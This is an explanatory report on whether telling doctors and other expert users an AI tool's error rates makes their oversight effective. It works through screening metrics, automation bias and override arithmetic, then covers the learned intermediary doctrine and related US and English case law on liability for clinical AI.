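# Does telling expert users an AI's error rates make human oversight effective?

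## What telling an expert the error rate is supposed to do

A doctor reads screening scans with the help of an AI tool, which the supplier has told the doctor is "95% accurate". The tool leaves the next scan unmarked. The doctor can accept the all-clear, look harder at the image, order another test or overrule the tool, but knows nothing about the tool's mistakes beyond that one figure. Much human oversight of AI takes this form. A trained professional (an expert user) sees a system's output and makes the final decision, having been told how often, or in what circumstances, the system is wrong. This report calls that information the disclosure. Judges who receive risk scores about defendants and lawyers who use research software are in much the same position as the doctor.

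People make two claims about disclosing error rates, and each needs its own evidence. The hopeful claim is that a doctor who knows how often the tool errs will catch some of its errors before they reach a patient. Doctors seem to think the figures matter. The physicians interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* did not take AI outputs at face value and wanted to judge systems by their error rates, false positives and predictive values.

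A sceptic would say that disclosing the error rate only makes the doctor answerable. On this view, it barely changes how the doctor reads scans, but after a missed cancer it lets the supplier say that the doctor knew the risk and signed the report anyway. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, fears that assistive AI will put "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" (Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025). Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that clinicians may be liable either way, for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation or for disregarding available information if they reject a right one.

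### One system, many error rates

"Error rate" can mean any of several figures. Suppose that 100,000 people have a screening scan and 500 of them have cancer. The base rate, or how common the condition is among the cases the system processes, is 0.5%. This is realistic, since readers in a large Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez reviews found between 5.0 and 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The tool flags 450 of the 500 cancers and misses 50. Among the 99,500 people without cancer, it wrongly flags 4,975 and correctly clears 94,525. All the usual measures can be calculated from these four counts.

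| Measure | What it is a share of | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or hit rate | True cases that the tool flags | 450 of 500 | 90% |
| Specificity, or correct rejection rate | Non-cases that the tool clears | 94,525 of 99,500 | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | Alarms that are right | 450 of 5,425 | 8.3% |
| False discovery rate | Alarms that are wrong | 4,975 of 5,425 | 91.7% |
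| Negative predictive value | All-clears that are right | 94,525 of 94,575 | 99.95% |
| False omission rate | All-clears that are wrong | 50 of 94,575 | about 1 in 1,890 |
| Accuracy | All outputs that are right | 94,975 of 100,000 | 95% |

Every row describes the same tool on the same patients, yet a doctor who had only one row would behave differently from a doctor who had only another. A doctor who knows the specificity may well read an alarm as near-certain cancer, when the chance is about one in twelve. A doctor who knows the positive predictive value learns that eleven alarms in twelve are false, and may start dismissing them all, including the real one. The sensitivity and the false omission rate both describe the same 50 patients, whose cancer the tool misses, but they seem to call for different responses. A sensitivity of 90% means that the tool misses one cancer in ten, which sounds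 like a reason to reread the scans it has cleared. The false omission rate means that a doctor would have to reread about 1,890 of those scans to find one cancer, which sounds like a reason to leave them alone.

Accuracy, the figure on the doctor's leaflet, is the least helpful of these measures. A program that cleared every scan without looking at it would miss every cancer, but it would be right 99,500 times in 100,000, making it over four percentage points more accurate than the tool.

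The base rate makes matters worse, because predictive values change with it while sensitivity and specificity, as properties of the test, do not. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide to performance figures for radiologists, note that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly have a disease prevalence of about 50%, mainly because this keeps the sample small. In such a study, the tool from the table would have a positive predictive value of about 95%, compared with 8.3% in the screening clinic. Roughly one in ten of its all-clears in the study would miss a cancer, a higher share than in the clinic. Klontzas and colleagues give a less extreme example, a commercially cleared tool for detecting embolisms with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. Where 3% of patients have an embolism, 63% of its flags are false. For AI that looks for bleeding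 in the brain, the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* puts the positive predictive value among unselected emergency patients at 50% to 61%.

### An average does not pick out the wrong output

Suppose the supplier discloses an accurate figure for the relevant patients, and the doctor learns that 8.3% of alarms are real. That figure applies equally to every alarm, so the doctor can't use it to tell which ones are real. For that, the doctor needs information that differs between true and false alarms, such as the look of the lesion, an older scan or the patient's history.

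In principle, a doctor could use the disclosed error rate to work out the odds that a flagged scan shows cancer, then adjust those odds using their own reading of the scan. Suppose the doctor finds a flagged scan suspicious, and such readings are 20 times as common among people with cancer as among people without it (a likelihood ratio of 20). The alarm alone gives odds of 450 to 4,975. The doctor's reading multiplies the first number by 20, which gives 9,000 to 4,975, or a 64% chance of cancer. If the doctor instead finds the scan reassuring, with a likelihood ratio of one tenth, the odds become 45 to 4,975, or a chance of under 1%. This calculation is valid only if the doctor does not tend to make mistakes on the same scans as the tool.

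*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an economic study of how workers use AI advice, expresses a similar idea as a cutoff rule. A worker gets the most answers right by taking the AI's recommendation whenever their confidence in their own first choice falls below a certain level. If the worker knows only the AI's average accuracy, the cutoff is that accuracy. An expert can therefore use the average to judge how sure to be before disagreeing with the AI.

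An average can cover very different cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system that checks whether sentences are factually correct. The system was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. Anyone who went by those averages would always defer to the system. But on the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Its accuracy on the remaining sentences works out at about 92%. Letting people decide the low-confidence sentences and the system decide the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

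There is some reason for developers to disclose an AI's confidence in each case, but Jain and colleagues found that raters relied on the AI too much when shown its verdict, reasoning and confidence. Their trust was better judged when they saw only search results and evidence. The raters were not trained fact-checkers, so the result may not apply to specialists. Still, people do seem to misjudge when their own knowledge is useful. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people combined their own judgment with an algorithm's. They relied on the algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable, and too little otherwise. Many systems don't help users tell these cases apart, and a radiologist in the prostate cancer interviews complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

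The average error rate is still useful, because an expert can hardly discover it alone. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that warns of sepsis, was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before anyone independent evaluated it. Sánchez reports that an outside study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians using the model had not recognised this, because they see alerts one patient at a time and don't see the results for the whole population.

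### When overriding the system helps

An override is a user's decision to go against the system's output. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a paper about overruling the majority vote of AI models, calculates the change in accuracy from overrides as the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong, divided by the number of cases. The same arithmetic applies when a person overrides a system.

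Take a yes/no task in which both kinds of mistake cost the same. The system errs with probability *e*. The expert overrides a share *w* of its wrong outputs and a share *r* of its right ones. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong output always gives the right answer and reversing a right output always gives the wrong one. Out of all cases, then, the overrides rescue *e* × *w* and spoil (1 − *e*) × *r*. They help only if

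*e* × *w* > (1 − *e*) × *r*, or equivalently *w* / *r* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

If an AI's error rate is 10%, an expert must be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one to improve on the AI's accuracy. The ratio rises to 19 at an error rate of 5% and 99 at 1%, so a reviewer must be eleven times as selective at 1% as at 10% just to break even. With more than two possible answers, the required ratio is higher still, because some overrides replace one wrong answer with another. This arithmetic is behind an argument in a JAMA essay of August 2026. According to Medical Economics, the argument is that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. Some of the essay's authors invest in AI.

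*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. Some participants were medical specialists and many were laypeople. The AI was right 77% of the time. People rejected its advice in 80% of cases where it contradicted a correct answer of theirs, and in 66% of cases where it contradicted a wrong one. If people stood by their answer whenever the AI agreed with them, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, they overrode about 45% of all wrong outputs and 18% of all right ones. That ratio of 2.5 is below the bar of about 3.3 that the formula sets for an AI with this accuracy, so in 100 average cases their overrides corrected about 10 wrong outputs and spoiled about 14 right ones.

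*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a similar result from a deception-detection experiment, this time with participants who had the model's accuracy figure. The model was 90% accurate, and participants also saw its predictions and information about its confidence. They scored 76%, but would have scored close to 89% by accepting every prediction.

Specialists with good evidence of their own can do far better. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI services that look for bleeding in the brain with radiologists who had the AI's results beside the scan. The AI missed 45 bleeds and raised 293 false alarms, an overall error rate of about 10%. At that rate, overriding the AI improves accuracy only if users override wrong outputs at more than 9 times the rate at which they override right ones. The radiologists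 missed 12 bleeds and raised 4 false alarms. Because they made only 16 mistakes, they must have overridden at least 322 of the AI's 338 wrong outputs and at most 16 of its roughly 3,100 right ones. Their override rate was therefore more than 190 times as high for wrong outputs as for right ones. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing an error rate, and a radiologist can look for the bleed on the scan directly.

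Berger and colleagues' model treats discrimination (the ability to tell right advice from wrong) separately from response bias (the general readiness to take advice). An average error rate like *e* bears on response bias. A doctor who hears that a tool is very good will probably override it less, and one who hears that it is poor will override it more, but neither gets better at spotting bad output. A shift in bias can still be worth having. In the hotel-review task, the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, so people would have scored higher by accepting more advice and checking the AI less.

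The harm done by overriding a right output rarely equals the harm avoided by overriding a wrong one. A missed cancer, for example, is worse than a false alarm. Let *k* be the first harm divided by the second. The threshold then becomes *k* × (1 − *e*) / *e*, which is best calculated separately for the screening tool's alarms and all-clears. If all errors were equally harmful, the threshold for overriding alarms would be 450 / 4,975, or 0.09, and the doctor would do best to dismiss every alarm, which would cut total errors from 5,025 to 500 but miss every cancer. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor must be at least 4.5 times as likely to dismiss a false alarm as a real one for the dismissals to do net good. For all-clears, the same weighting lowers the threshold from 1,890 to about 38, and neither threshold can be calculated from the tool's 95% accuracy alone.

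### Effective oversight and automation bias

Effective oversight can now be defined as review that corrects more of the system's errors than it introduces, weighted by how serious they are. Other definitions are similar. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using a system, and Gaube and colleagues judge it by the reduced likelihood and severity of harm. The weighted definition adds a strict comparison with the AI working alone. In the pooled figures of Berger and colleagues, people with AI advice did better than people without it but worse than the AI. A hospital could fairly call that useful assistance, but it failed as oversight of the AI.

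In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for an effective overseer: power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions for the role. They argue that the first three together suffice for moral responsibility. If that is right, anyone fit to check a system is also fairly answerable for it, so disclosure that makes an expert an effective overseer also makes the expert open to blame. The danger is that an institution can also assign legal or professional blame to a doctor who lacked the knowledge or the power, and disclosure can help it do so by producing a record that the doctor had been warned.

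Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its failure to raise an alarm, instead of checking other available evidence. The idea comes from aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes in full the definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction or alarm, from omission errors, in which they overlook a problem because the machine failed to detect it. In the screening example, the doctor makes a commission error by sending one of the 4,975 healthy people for treatment because of the alarm, and an omission error by passing over one of the 50 missed cancers because no alarm came. The term also appears in Article 14 of the European Union's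 AI Act, which, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output.

Following the machine is not in itself a bias. A doctor who accepts an all-clear after weighing the tiny false omission rate against the cost of a second reading has made a reasonable choice, even in the one case in 1,890 where the all-clear is wrong. The test is whether the person can tell good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) applies this to research methods, arguing that asking users how much they trust a system does not show whether they rely on it when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. Of the 22 experiments it reviewed, 20 used novices, which is a good reason for caution in applying such work to doctors and judges. Direct tests of automation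 bias in radiologists have found large effects, though under artificial conditions.

### What has to hold for disclosure to work

An expert can use a disclosed error rate to check an AI's output only if the expert reads and understands it and it is relevant to the patients or cases at hand. The expert also needs independent evidence about the case, and the time and authority to act on it. The supplier can help make the error rate noticeable, clear and relevant, but the evidence, time and authority depend mostly on the hospital, court or firm.

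An expert first has to interpret the error rate. Klontzas and colleagues describe a "buyer beware" approach in which radiologists must work out for themselves what a vendor's figures imply for their patients. This takes time, and the lack of standard reporting makes it harder.

Doctors often misunderstand error rates, even though they use tests every day. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (2015), by Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, reviewed 24 studies. Between 76% and 88% of doctors could pick the correct definition of sensitivity from those they were shown. But when they had to combine the base rate with sensitivity and specificity to estimate how likely disease was after a test, the share who got it right ranged from 0% to 61% across thirteen studies, and most errors were overestimates. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites a well-known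 version of the mistake, in which clinicians take the sensitivity for the positive predictive value. With the screening tool, that would mean thinking that 90% of people with an alarm have cancer, when only 8.3% do. The wording of the disclosure also affects understanding. In one randomised trial in the Whiting review, 23% of answers were correct when doctors received probabilities, 48% when they received counts of people, and 73% when they received counts with a diagram. "Of 5,425 people with an alarm, 450 have cancer" is a better disclosure than any percentage in the table. Other experiments have tested which kind of rate helps operators most.

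Even if a doctor understands a published figure perfectly, it may not apply to their own patients. Approval studies often have a prevalence of about 50%, so Klontzas and colleagues advise hospitals to test a tool on their own scans, with their own machines and patient mix, before relying on the published numbers.

The override calculation depends on the expert having independent evidence, which can be lacking even when the expert has never seen the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a second person, working without AI, settled disagreements between the AI and a first person. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person sided with the AI more than half the time. People evidently tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI, so a second look at those images adds less than the likelihood-ratio calculation would suggest.

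AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, notes that automation bias is a particular risk under time pressure and heavy workload. It adds that hospitals often bring in AI to reduce workload, but that this works only if clinicians review the AI's outputs less carefully. A doctor who gave each of the 94,575 all-clears a full second reading would catch more of the 50 missed cancers but save no time.

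A reject button alone does not give an overseer authority. Sterz and colleagues use the word "pseudo-options" for controls that make no difference, such as when a stop button does not work or others ignore the overseer's decisions by default. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding the AI should not harm a person's career when they are judged by the number of cases they handle. In the model in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers whose employer rewards reliance on the AI accept its recommendation even when their own judgment is more likely to be right, while workers whose employer penalises reliance reject advice that would have improved their work. Workers may do either even if they know the error rate exactly. A doctor who fears a lawsuit more for departing from the tool's advice than for following it has a similar reason to disregard the error rate.

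## The learned intermediary doctrine in drug and device law

Manufacturers must ordinarily warn the people who use their products. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a sixty-year-old rule in American law, the maker of a prescription drug must instead warn the doctor, and if that warning is adequate, it owes the patient none. Courts also apply the doctrine to many medical devices, and every state has adopted it "in some iteration", according to a ruling that the Drug & Device Law Blog quotes. If judges come to treat a clinical AI tool like a drug, a supplier that has told doctors the tool's error rate could invoke the doctrine as a defense against a patient whose cancer the tool missed.

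### What passes to the doctor

Groban (2024), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, explained that the maker must warn doctors about any risk that is more than negligible and that the medical profession does not generally know. Once it has done so, the doctor takes on the duty to give the patient the information needed to make an informed choice. If the doctor withholds an adequate warning from the patient, the patient can sue the doctor but not the maker. If the warning was inadequate, the patient can sue the maker, but must prove that the failure to warn the doctor caused the injury. The maker's failure does not create a separate duty to warn the patient.

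Section 6(d) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) states the rule. The Restatement is published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law carry great weight in court. Makers must give reasonable warnings to health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm" by following them. If a maker knows, or has reason to know, that providers will not be in that position, it must warn the patient directly. As written, the rule depends on the doctor being able to act on the warning.

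Courts give several reasons for the rule. A doctor can weigh a drug's general risks against one patient's needs, while a patient has little means of judging technical information and might refuse a treatment that would save their life. The oldest reason is that a doctor can use a warning that would be useless to a patient. It comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1966), which gave the doctrine its name.

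Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a brand of chloroquine, every day for about four years. Doctors widely prescribed chloroquine for arthritis, but it destroyed retinal cells in a small share of patients, whom nobody could identify in advance. It permanently damaged Cornish's sight. Sterling, the manufacturer, argued that it had no duty to warn of harm to a few unusually sensitive people. Some courts had accepted that argument for goods sold over the counter, because buyers who do not know of their own allergy cannot act on a warning about it. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument for prescription drugs and ruled against Sterling, in the decision that brought the phrase "learned intermediary" into the law. The judges reasoned that if a doctor knows of the side effect and its symptoms, there is "an excellent chance that injury to the patient can be avoided", particularly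 when the injury develops slowly. They cited no evidence of how often warned doctors do avoid it.

### Would a better warning have changed anything?

A patient who proves that a warning was inadequate must still prove that a better one would have prevented the injury. Courts usually decide this by looking at what the patient's own doctor would have done with a better warning.

In *Ackermann v. Wyeth* (2008), Chief Judge Edith Jones of the federal Fifth Circuit considered the case of a doctor who already knew a drug's risk. Martin Ackermann, who had severe depression, took the antidepressant Effexor for about a week in January 2002. His psychiatrist, Thomas Sonn, saw him four times in eight days, then switched him to another drug because of side effects. Ackermann killed himself five days later. The Effexor label mentioned suicide twice and gave a rate for suicide attempts. It listed them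 as "infrequent", meaning that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 patients had made one in the company's tests before the drug went on sale.

Ackermann's widow argued that Wyeth had failed to warn of the danger. Jones accepted that the disclosed risk might have differed significantly from the risk Wyeth knew about, and cited an earlier ruling that a company that prints a figure must get it roughly right. But the court never decided whether Wyeth's figure was right. Sonn had testified that he knew the risk from his training and from treating other patients, and that the stronger warning the widow proposed would not have changed his prescription or his monitoring. Under Texas law she had to show that a proper warning would have changed the doctor's decision, so his testimony ended the case. Sonn does not seem to have ignored the danger, since he had watched his patient closely. The ruling is still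 troubling, because it lets a maker disclose a wrong number and escape liability if the expert would have done the same with the right one. A doctor also has some reason to testify that the right number would have changed nothing, since the alternative is to admit having given the patient a treatment that better information would have ruled out.

The widow also asked the court to presume that doctors read and heed adequate warnings, which would have required Wyeth to produce evidence that Sonn would not have done so. Some courts use this presumption in ordinary product cases, partly because the injured user may not be alive to testify. Jones refused to extend it to Texas drug cases, where the doctor's decision is the one that matters. But the federal First Circuit, applying Massachusetts law in *Garside v. Osco Drug* (1992), did presume that a doctor would have heeded a proper warning. Even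 where the presumption applies, it may not help patients much, because some judges take "heed" to mean only that the doctor would have considered the extra risk, and a doctor could do that and still prescribe the drug.

In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004), the federal Ninth Circuit ruled against a patient's widow because the doctor had not read the manufacturer's warnings before prescribing an antidepressant, so a better warning would have gone unread too. On that reasoning, a manufacturer with a poor warning is better protected from liability when fewer doctors read warnings.

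In *Sterling Drug*, doctors' reading habits counted against the company instead. Sterling had added the retinal damage to its "product card" for Aralen in 1960, but jurors could conclude from the testimony that doctors did not regularly consult such cards. The company wrote to all doctors about the danger only in January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug. Sterling blamed her doctors for not keeping up with the literature, but the Eighth Circuit replied that a maker which had not made reasonable efforts to warn was liable "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done". The two decisions would support opposite sides if an AI supplier put its tool's error rate deep in a manual that no radiologist opens. A patient could argue that the supplier had not made a reasonable effort to reach doctors, and the supplier could argue that they would not have read a clearer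 figure either.

### Himes v. Somatics and the patient's own decision

Michelle Himes had severe depression that grew worse despite at least nine drugs. Her doctor, Raymond Fidaleo, gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times, using a device that passes a brief current through the head to set off a seizure. Himes said she had heard only about short-term memory loss. She sued Somatics, the device's maker, alleging that it had failed to tell Fidaleo about the risk of permanent brain damage and severe amnesia, and that she had suffered these injuries as a result.

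Somatics asked a federal court to decide the case without a trial. For that purpose alone, it assumed that its device had caused the injuries and that its warning was inadequate. It argued that it should still win because Fidaleo had testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway, and the trial court agreed. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit found that no reasonable juror could think Fidaleo would have changed his prescription, but that jurors might think he would have passed a stronger warning on to Himes. It therefore asked the California Supreme Court to settle a point of state law, a procedure known as certifying a question. The question was whether the patient must show that the doctor would have prescribed differently, or whether she can instead show that the doctor would have told her of the risk and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment.

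The California court held that the patient can win by the second route, but made it fairly difficult, because she must show that a prudent person would have refused the treatment even though the doctor still recommended it. Her own testimony is not enough, since anyone who has been injured may sincerely believe that they would have said no. Relevant evidence includes how ill she was and what other treatments she had tried. Groban conceded that it "may well be a rare case" in which a prudent patient refuses a last resort that the doctor thinks necessary to save her life, and left the federal courts to decide whether Himes's case was one.

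Before this decision, a manufacturer in California could hope to end a lawsuit with the doctor's testimony that he would have prescribed the product anyway. That testimony is still relevant but no longer enough to end the case. Some claims would still fail under the new test. Ackermann's widow might have lost under it too, because Sonn said he would not have mentioned drug-triggered suicide to his patient unless the law required it. The ruling also binds only California courts, and few other state supreme courts had expressly considered whether a plaintiff can prove causation by showing that the patient would have refused the treatment if warned.

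The court did not decide whether a doctor's failure to read a warning breaks the chain of causation. A lawyer for Somatics had argued that it did, asserting that Fidaleo never read any of the material the company sent him. Groban wrote that this issue was outside the certified question, and he also declined to say how a doctor's negligence in reading warnings or passing them on would affect the analysis.

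### A defence of the rule, and its limits

None of these decisions depended on whether warnings change prescribing or how often warned doctors prevent the harm. In Texas, a drug warning that specifically mentions the injury is adequate as a matter of law. Doctors' general habits can be relevant to whether a maker tried hard enough to reach them, as in *Sterling Drug*, but once a warning is adequate, the maker has met its duty to warn even if most doctors go on prescribing as before.

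There are good reasons for this approach. A court has to assign responsibility for one injury, and the doctor is usually the only person involved who has examined the patient and knows the product. Malpractice law gives the doctor a reason to take warnings seriously. A maker that has given a warning can still be sued for defective design. For drugs, however, that claim is narrow, because section 6(c) of the Restatement requires the patient to show that the drug's risks so outweigh its benefits that no reasonable doctor who knew both would prescribe it to any class of patients.

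Courts have also refused to apply the rule where nobody was acting as an intermediary. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), the Ninth Circuit required a vaccine maker to see that warnings reached the public, because no doctor weighed the risk for each person at a mass immunisation clinic. West Virginia's highest court rejected the doctrine altogether in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007), partly because drug companies had begun advertising to patients. The state legislature adopted the doctrine by statute in 2016.

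A specific warning can have little effect, as *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (Owens, 2017) shows. The Washington Supreme Court case concerned Fred Taylor, whose surgeon, Scott Bildsten, removed his prostate with the company's da Vinci robot. The company had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index under 30 and to avoid anyone with earlier lower abdominal surgery, and had warned that the patient must lie tilted steeply head-down. Taylor's body mass index was 39, he had had three earlier lower abdominal operations, and Bildsten did not tilt him steeply because of his weight. Bildsten was performing his first robotic prostate operation without supervision, and he knew that Taylor "was not an optimal candidate". Taylor suffered a torn rectum and severe complications, and died about four years later.

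Bildsten could have checked each of these warnings against his patient's condition. The disclosure did not stop the operation, but it helped the company, since the jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning him. The doctors and the hospital had already settled for undisclosed amounts, according to the Associated Press (2017).

The Washington Supreme Court then voted six to three to order a new trial, holding that the company also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot. Owens based this duty on a state statute that requires warnings "with the product", and on the hospital's power to decide who may operate. Taylor's hospital approved surgeons after two supervised operations, and others in the state after three or four. Experts testified that surgeons gain confidence with the robot only after 150 to 250 operations. A hospital that knows the risks can set a stricter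 requirement. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of manufacturers' duties. The state's hospital association had sided with Intuitive, arguing that a hospital is not best placed to choose a patient's procedure. That is true of Bildsten's choice of procedure for Taylor, but it hardly applies to the hospital's rule that let him operate unsupervised after two supervised operations.

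### How an error rate differs from a side effect

A drug's side-effect rate and an AI tool's error rate both describe a group, and neither identifies who in it will be harmed. Nobody could tell in advance which patients chloroquine would injure, but a doctor who knew about the danger could watch for failing vision and stop the drug. A screening tool's average error rate doesn't give the doctor a comparable warning sign to watch for.

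Some disclosures about AI would work more like a drug warning. If a supplier reported that its tool often misses tumours in dense breast tissue, a radiologist could see which scans showed dense tissue and read those more carefully. How well the doctrine fits AI may therefore depend more on whether the supplier discloses the circumstances in which the tool fails than on the fact that the product is software. Even if the supplier discloses only an average error rate, a doctor who can check the scan independently, like the radiologists looking for brain bleeds, may still be able to catch its errors. But a doctor with no time for a second look, or no independent evidence, is hardly "in a position to reduce the risks of harm" in the Restatement's sense.

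The causation test also fits error rates badly. Suppose the supplier of the screening tool in the earlier example discloses a sensitivity of 90% when the true figure is 80%. The tool misses 100 cancers instead of 50, and the false omission rate is about 1 in 946 instead of 1 in 1,890. A doctor who accepted the tool's all-clears knowing only the disclosed figure may honestly testify that she would have accepted them had she known the true one. Under the test in *Ackermann*, her testimony would defeat the patient's failure-to-warn claim, even though the supplier had concealed half of the missed cancers.

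A hospital choosing software to screen 100,000 people would care a great deal about 50 more missed cancers, but a doctor reading one scan at a time would be unlikely to notice the difference. The hospital can also compare products, test them on its own patients and decide which scans need a second human reading. The result in *Taylor* therefore seems even better suited to AI than to surgical robots.

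### Applying the doctrine to clinical software

Scholars disagree about how far the doctrine should protect AI developers. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish software that advises a clinician from a chatbot that advises a patient. They argue that the doctrine may still protect a developer from claims that it failed to warn the patient when a hospital's record system flags a drug interaction for a doctor. The reason for that protection disappears when a chatbot tells a patient which drugs are safe together, because no doctor is involved.

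Some software falls between the two. Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, imagines a chatbot that sorts patients by suicide risk. Clinicians nominally review its output, but they see only the cases it rates above a set level, and they have accepted 99% of its low-risk ratings. A court that followed *Davis* might decide that nobody exercised medical judgment about the patients rated below that level. Xu would make liability depend on how far a system operates without meaningful human review, whatever its official classification.

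Xu also objects more broadly that the doctrine is a "categorical mismatch" for generative AI. Courts assume that the doctor is well placed to judge a product's risks, but a language model can invent a persuasive justification that the developer is better placed to detect than a busy clinician. In Xu's main example, also hypothetical, a model cites nonexistent guidelines to recommend the full dose of the blood thinner apixaban for a frail 82-year-old, who then bleeds severely. But a doctor could quickly check that dose against the drug's prescribing information, which calls for a lower dose when a patient meets two of three criteria, and this patient meets all three. Xu's argument is stronger for outputs that a doctor cannot check against a label, such as a risk score computed from hundreds of variables. *Beyond Automation* (2026) is more cautious, treating the doctrine as a useful analogy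 that becomes strained when a clinician cannot realistically verify the system or does not control the conditions needed for oversight.

Tschider (2025) argues in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* that injured patients will be more likely to go uncompensated if courts rely on doctors' expertise and the decisions of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The *Himes* route may not help these patients much. A patient who isn't told that software read her scan cannot consider its error rate. Even if she is told, an all-clear gives her no treatment to decline, and at most she could ask for another test.

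Developers can also use the promise of human review to protect themselves. Under a 2016 statute, the FDA does not regulate certain software if its maker intends clinicians to be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, warn that a developer could claim this intention and label the software as unsuitable for use without professional review. If the claim succeeded, the developer would avoid regulation and could argue that it supplied a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. A doctor who relied mainly on the software would be using it against the label and would be liable for negligence. Licence terms often shift liability to the hospital or doctor as well.

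Evans and Pasquale suggest using the developer's label as evidence of a defect. If the developer has promised that doctors can review the software's reasoning, the patient's lawyer can ask the doctor to explain that reasoning to the jury. If the doctor cannot, that shows the product departs from its intended design, which is a manufacturing defect. They also propose design-defect claims when the training data do not represent the patients the software is used on. Neither claim depends on what the doctor would have done with a better warning, so neither would fail for the reason Ackermann's widow lost.

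Courts have barely begun to address these questions, and there appears to be no reported decision on whether disclosing a diagnostic tool's error rate to a doctor protects its developer. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* (2026) reports that judges have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, especially when it only informs or advises. Crowell & Moring's *unhappy consumers will drive the next wave of ai lawsuits* discusses *Lowe v. Cerner*, but that suit concerned software for entering medical orders. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product in a design claim, and the parties settled in January 2026 before any appeal. Congress could act before the courts do by passing the proposed RISE Act, which would give immunity to some developers who disclose.

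### The doctor who follows or rejects the AI

The learned intermediary doctrine sets the manufacturer's duty. As Etkin and Joralemon stress, the doctor's duty comes from malpractice law and depends on what a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty would have done. At present this favours conventional treatment. A doctor who gives the usual drug is normally safe from liability, even if the AI correctly recommended an unusual one, but a doctor who follows the AI's advice to use an unusual drug and harms the patient is at much greater risk. The safest course for doctors is therefore to use AI only to confirm decisions they would have made anyway, which means ignoring its unconventional advice even when it is good.

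That could change as AI becomes ordinary practice. Etkin and Joralemon note that other scholars expect doctors will one day be liable for not consulting it. They advise doctors to record why they accept or reject a tool's suggestion. Jurors may also judge these choices differently from legal scholars, and researchers have tested this with mock juries.

English law addresses similar questions through *Bolam* (1957), another case about electroconvulsive therapy, in which the court held that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. A later case added that the opinion must be logically defensible. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that an AI's better average performance does not by itself oblige a doctor to follow it. The hospital or health service must also have endorsed the tool, and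 doctors must have both information about it before adoption and help in interpreting each output. An error rate provides some of that information but does not help doctors interpret individual outputs. Knowing the error rate may still raise the standard a doctor must meet, because English courts take into account any relevant knowledge a defendant has beyond the ordinary. A doctor who had read that a tool often fails on a certain kind of scan would find it harder to defend accepting the tool's all-clear on such a scan.

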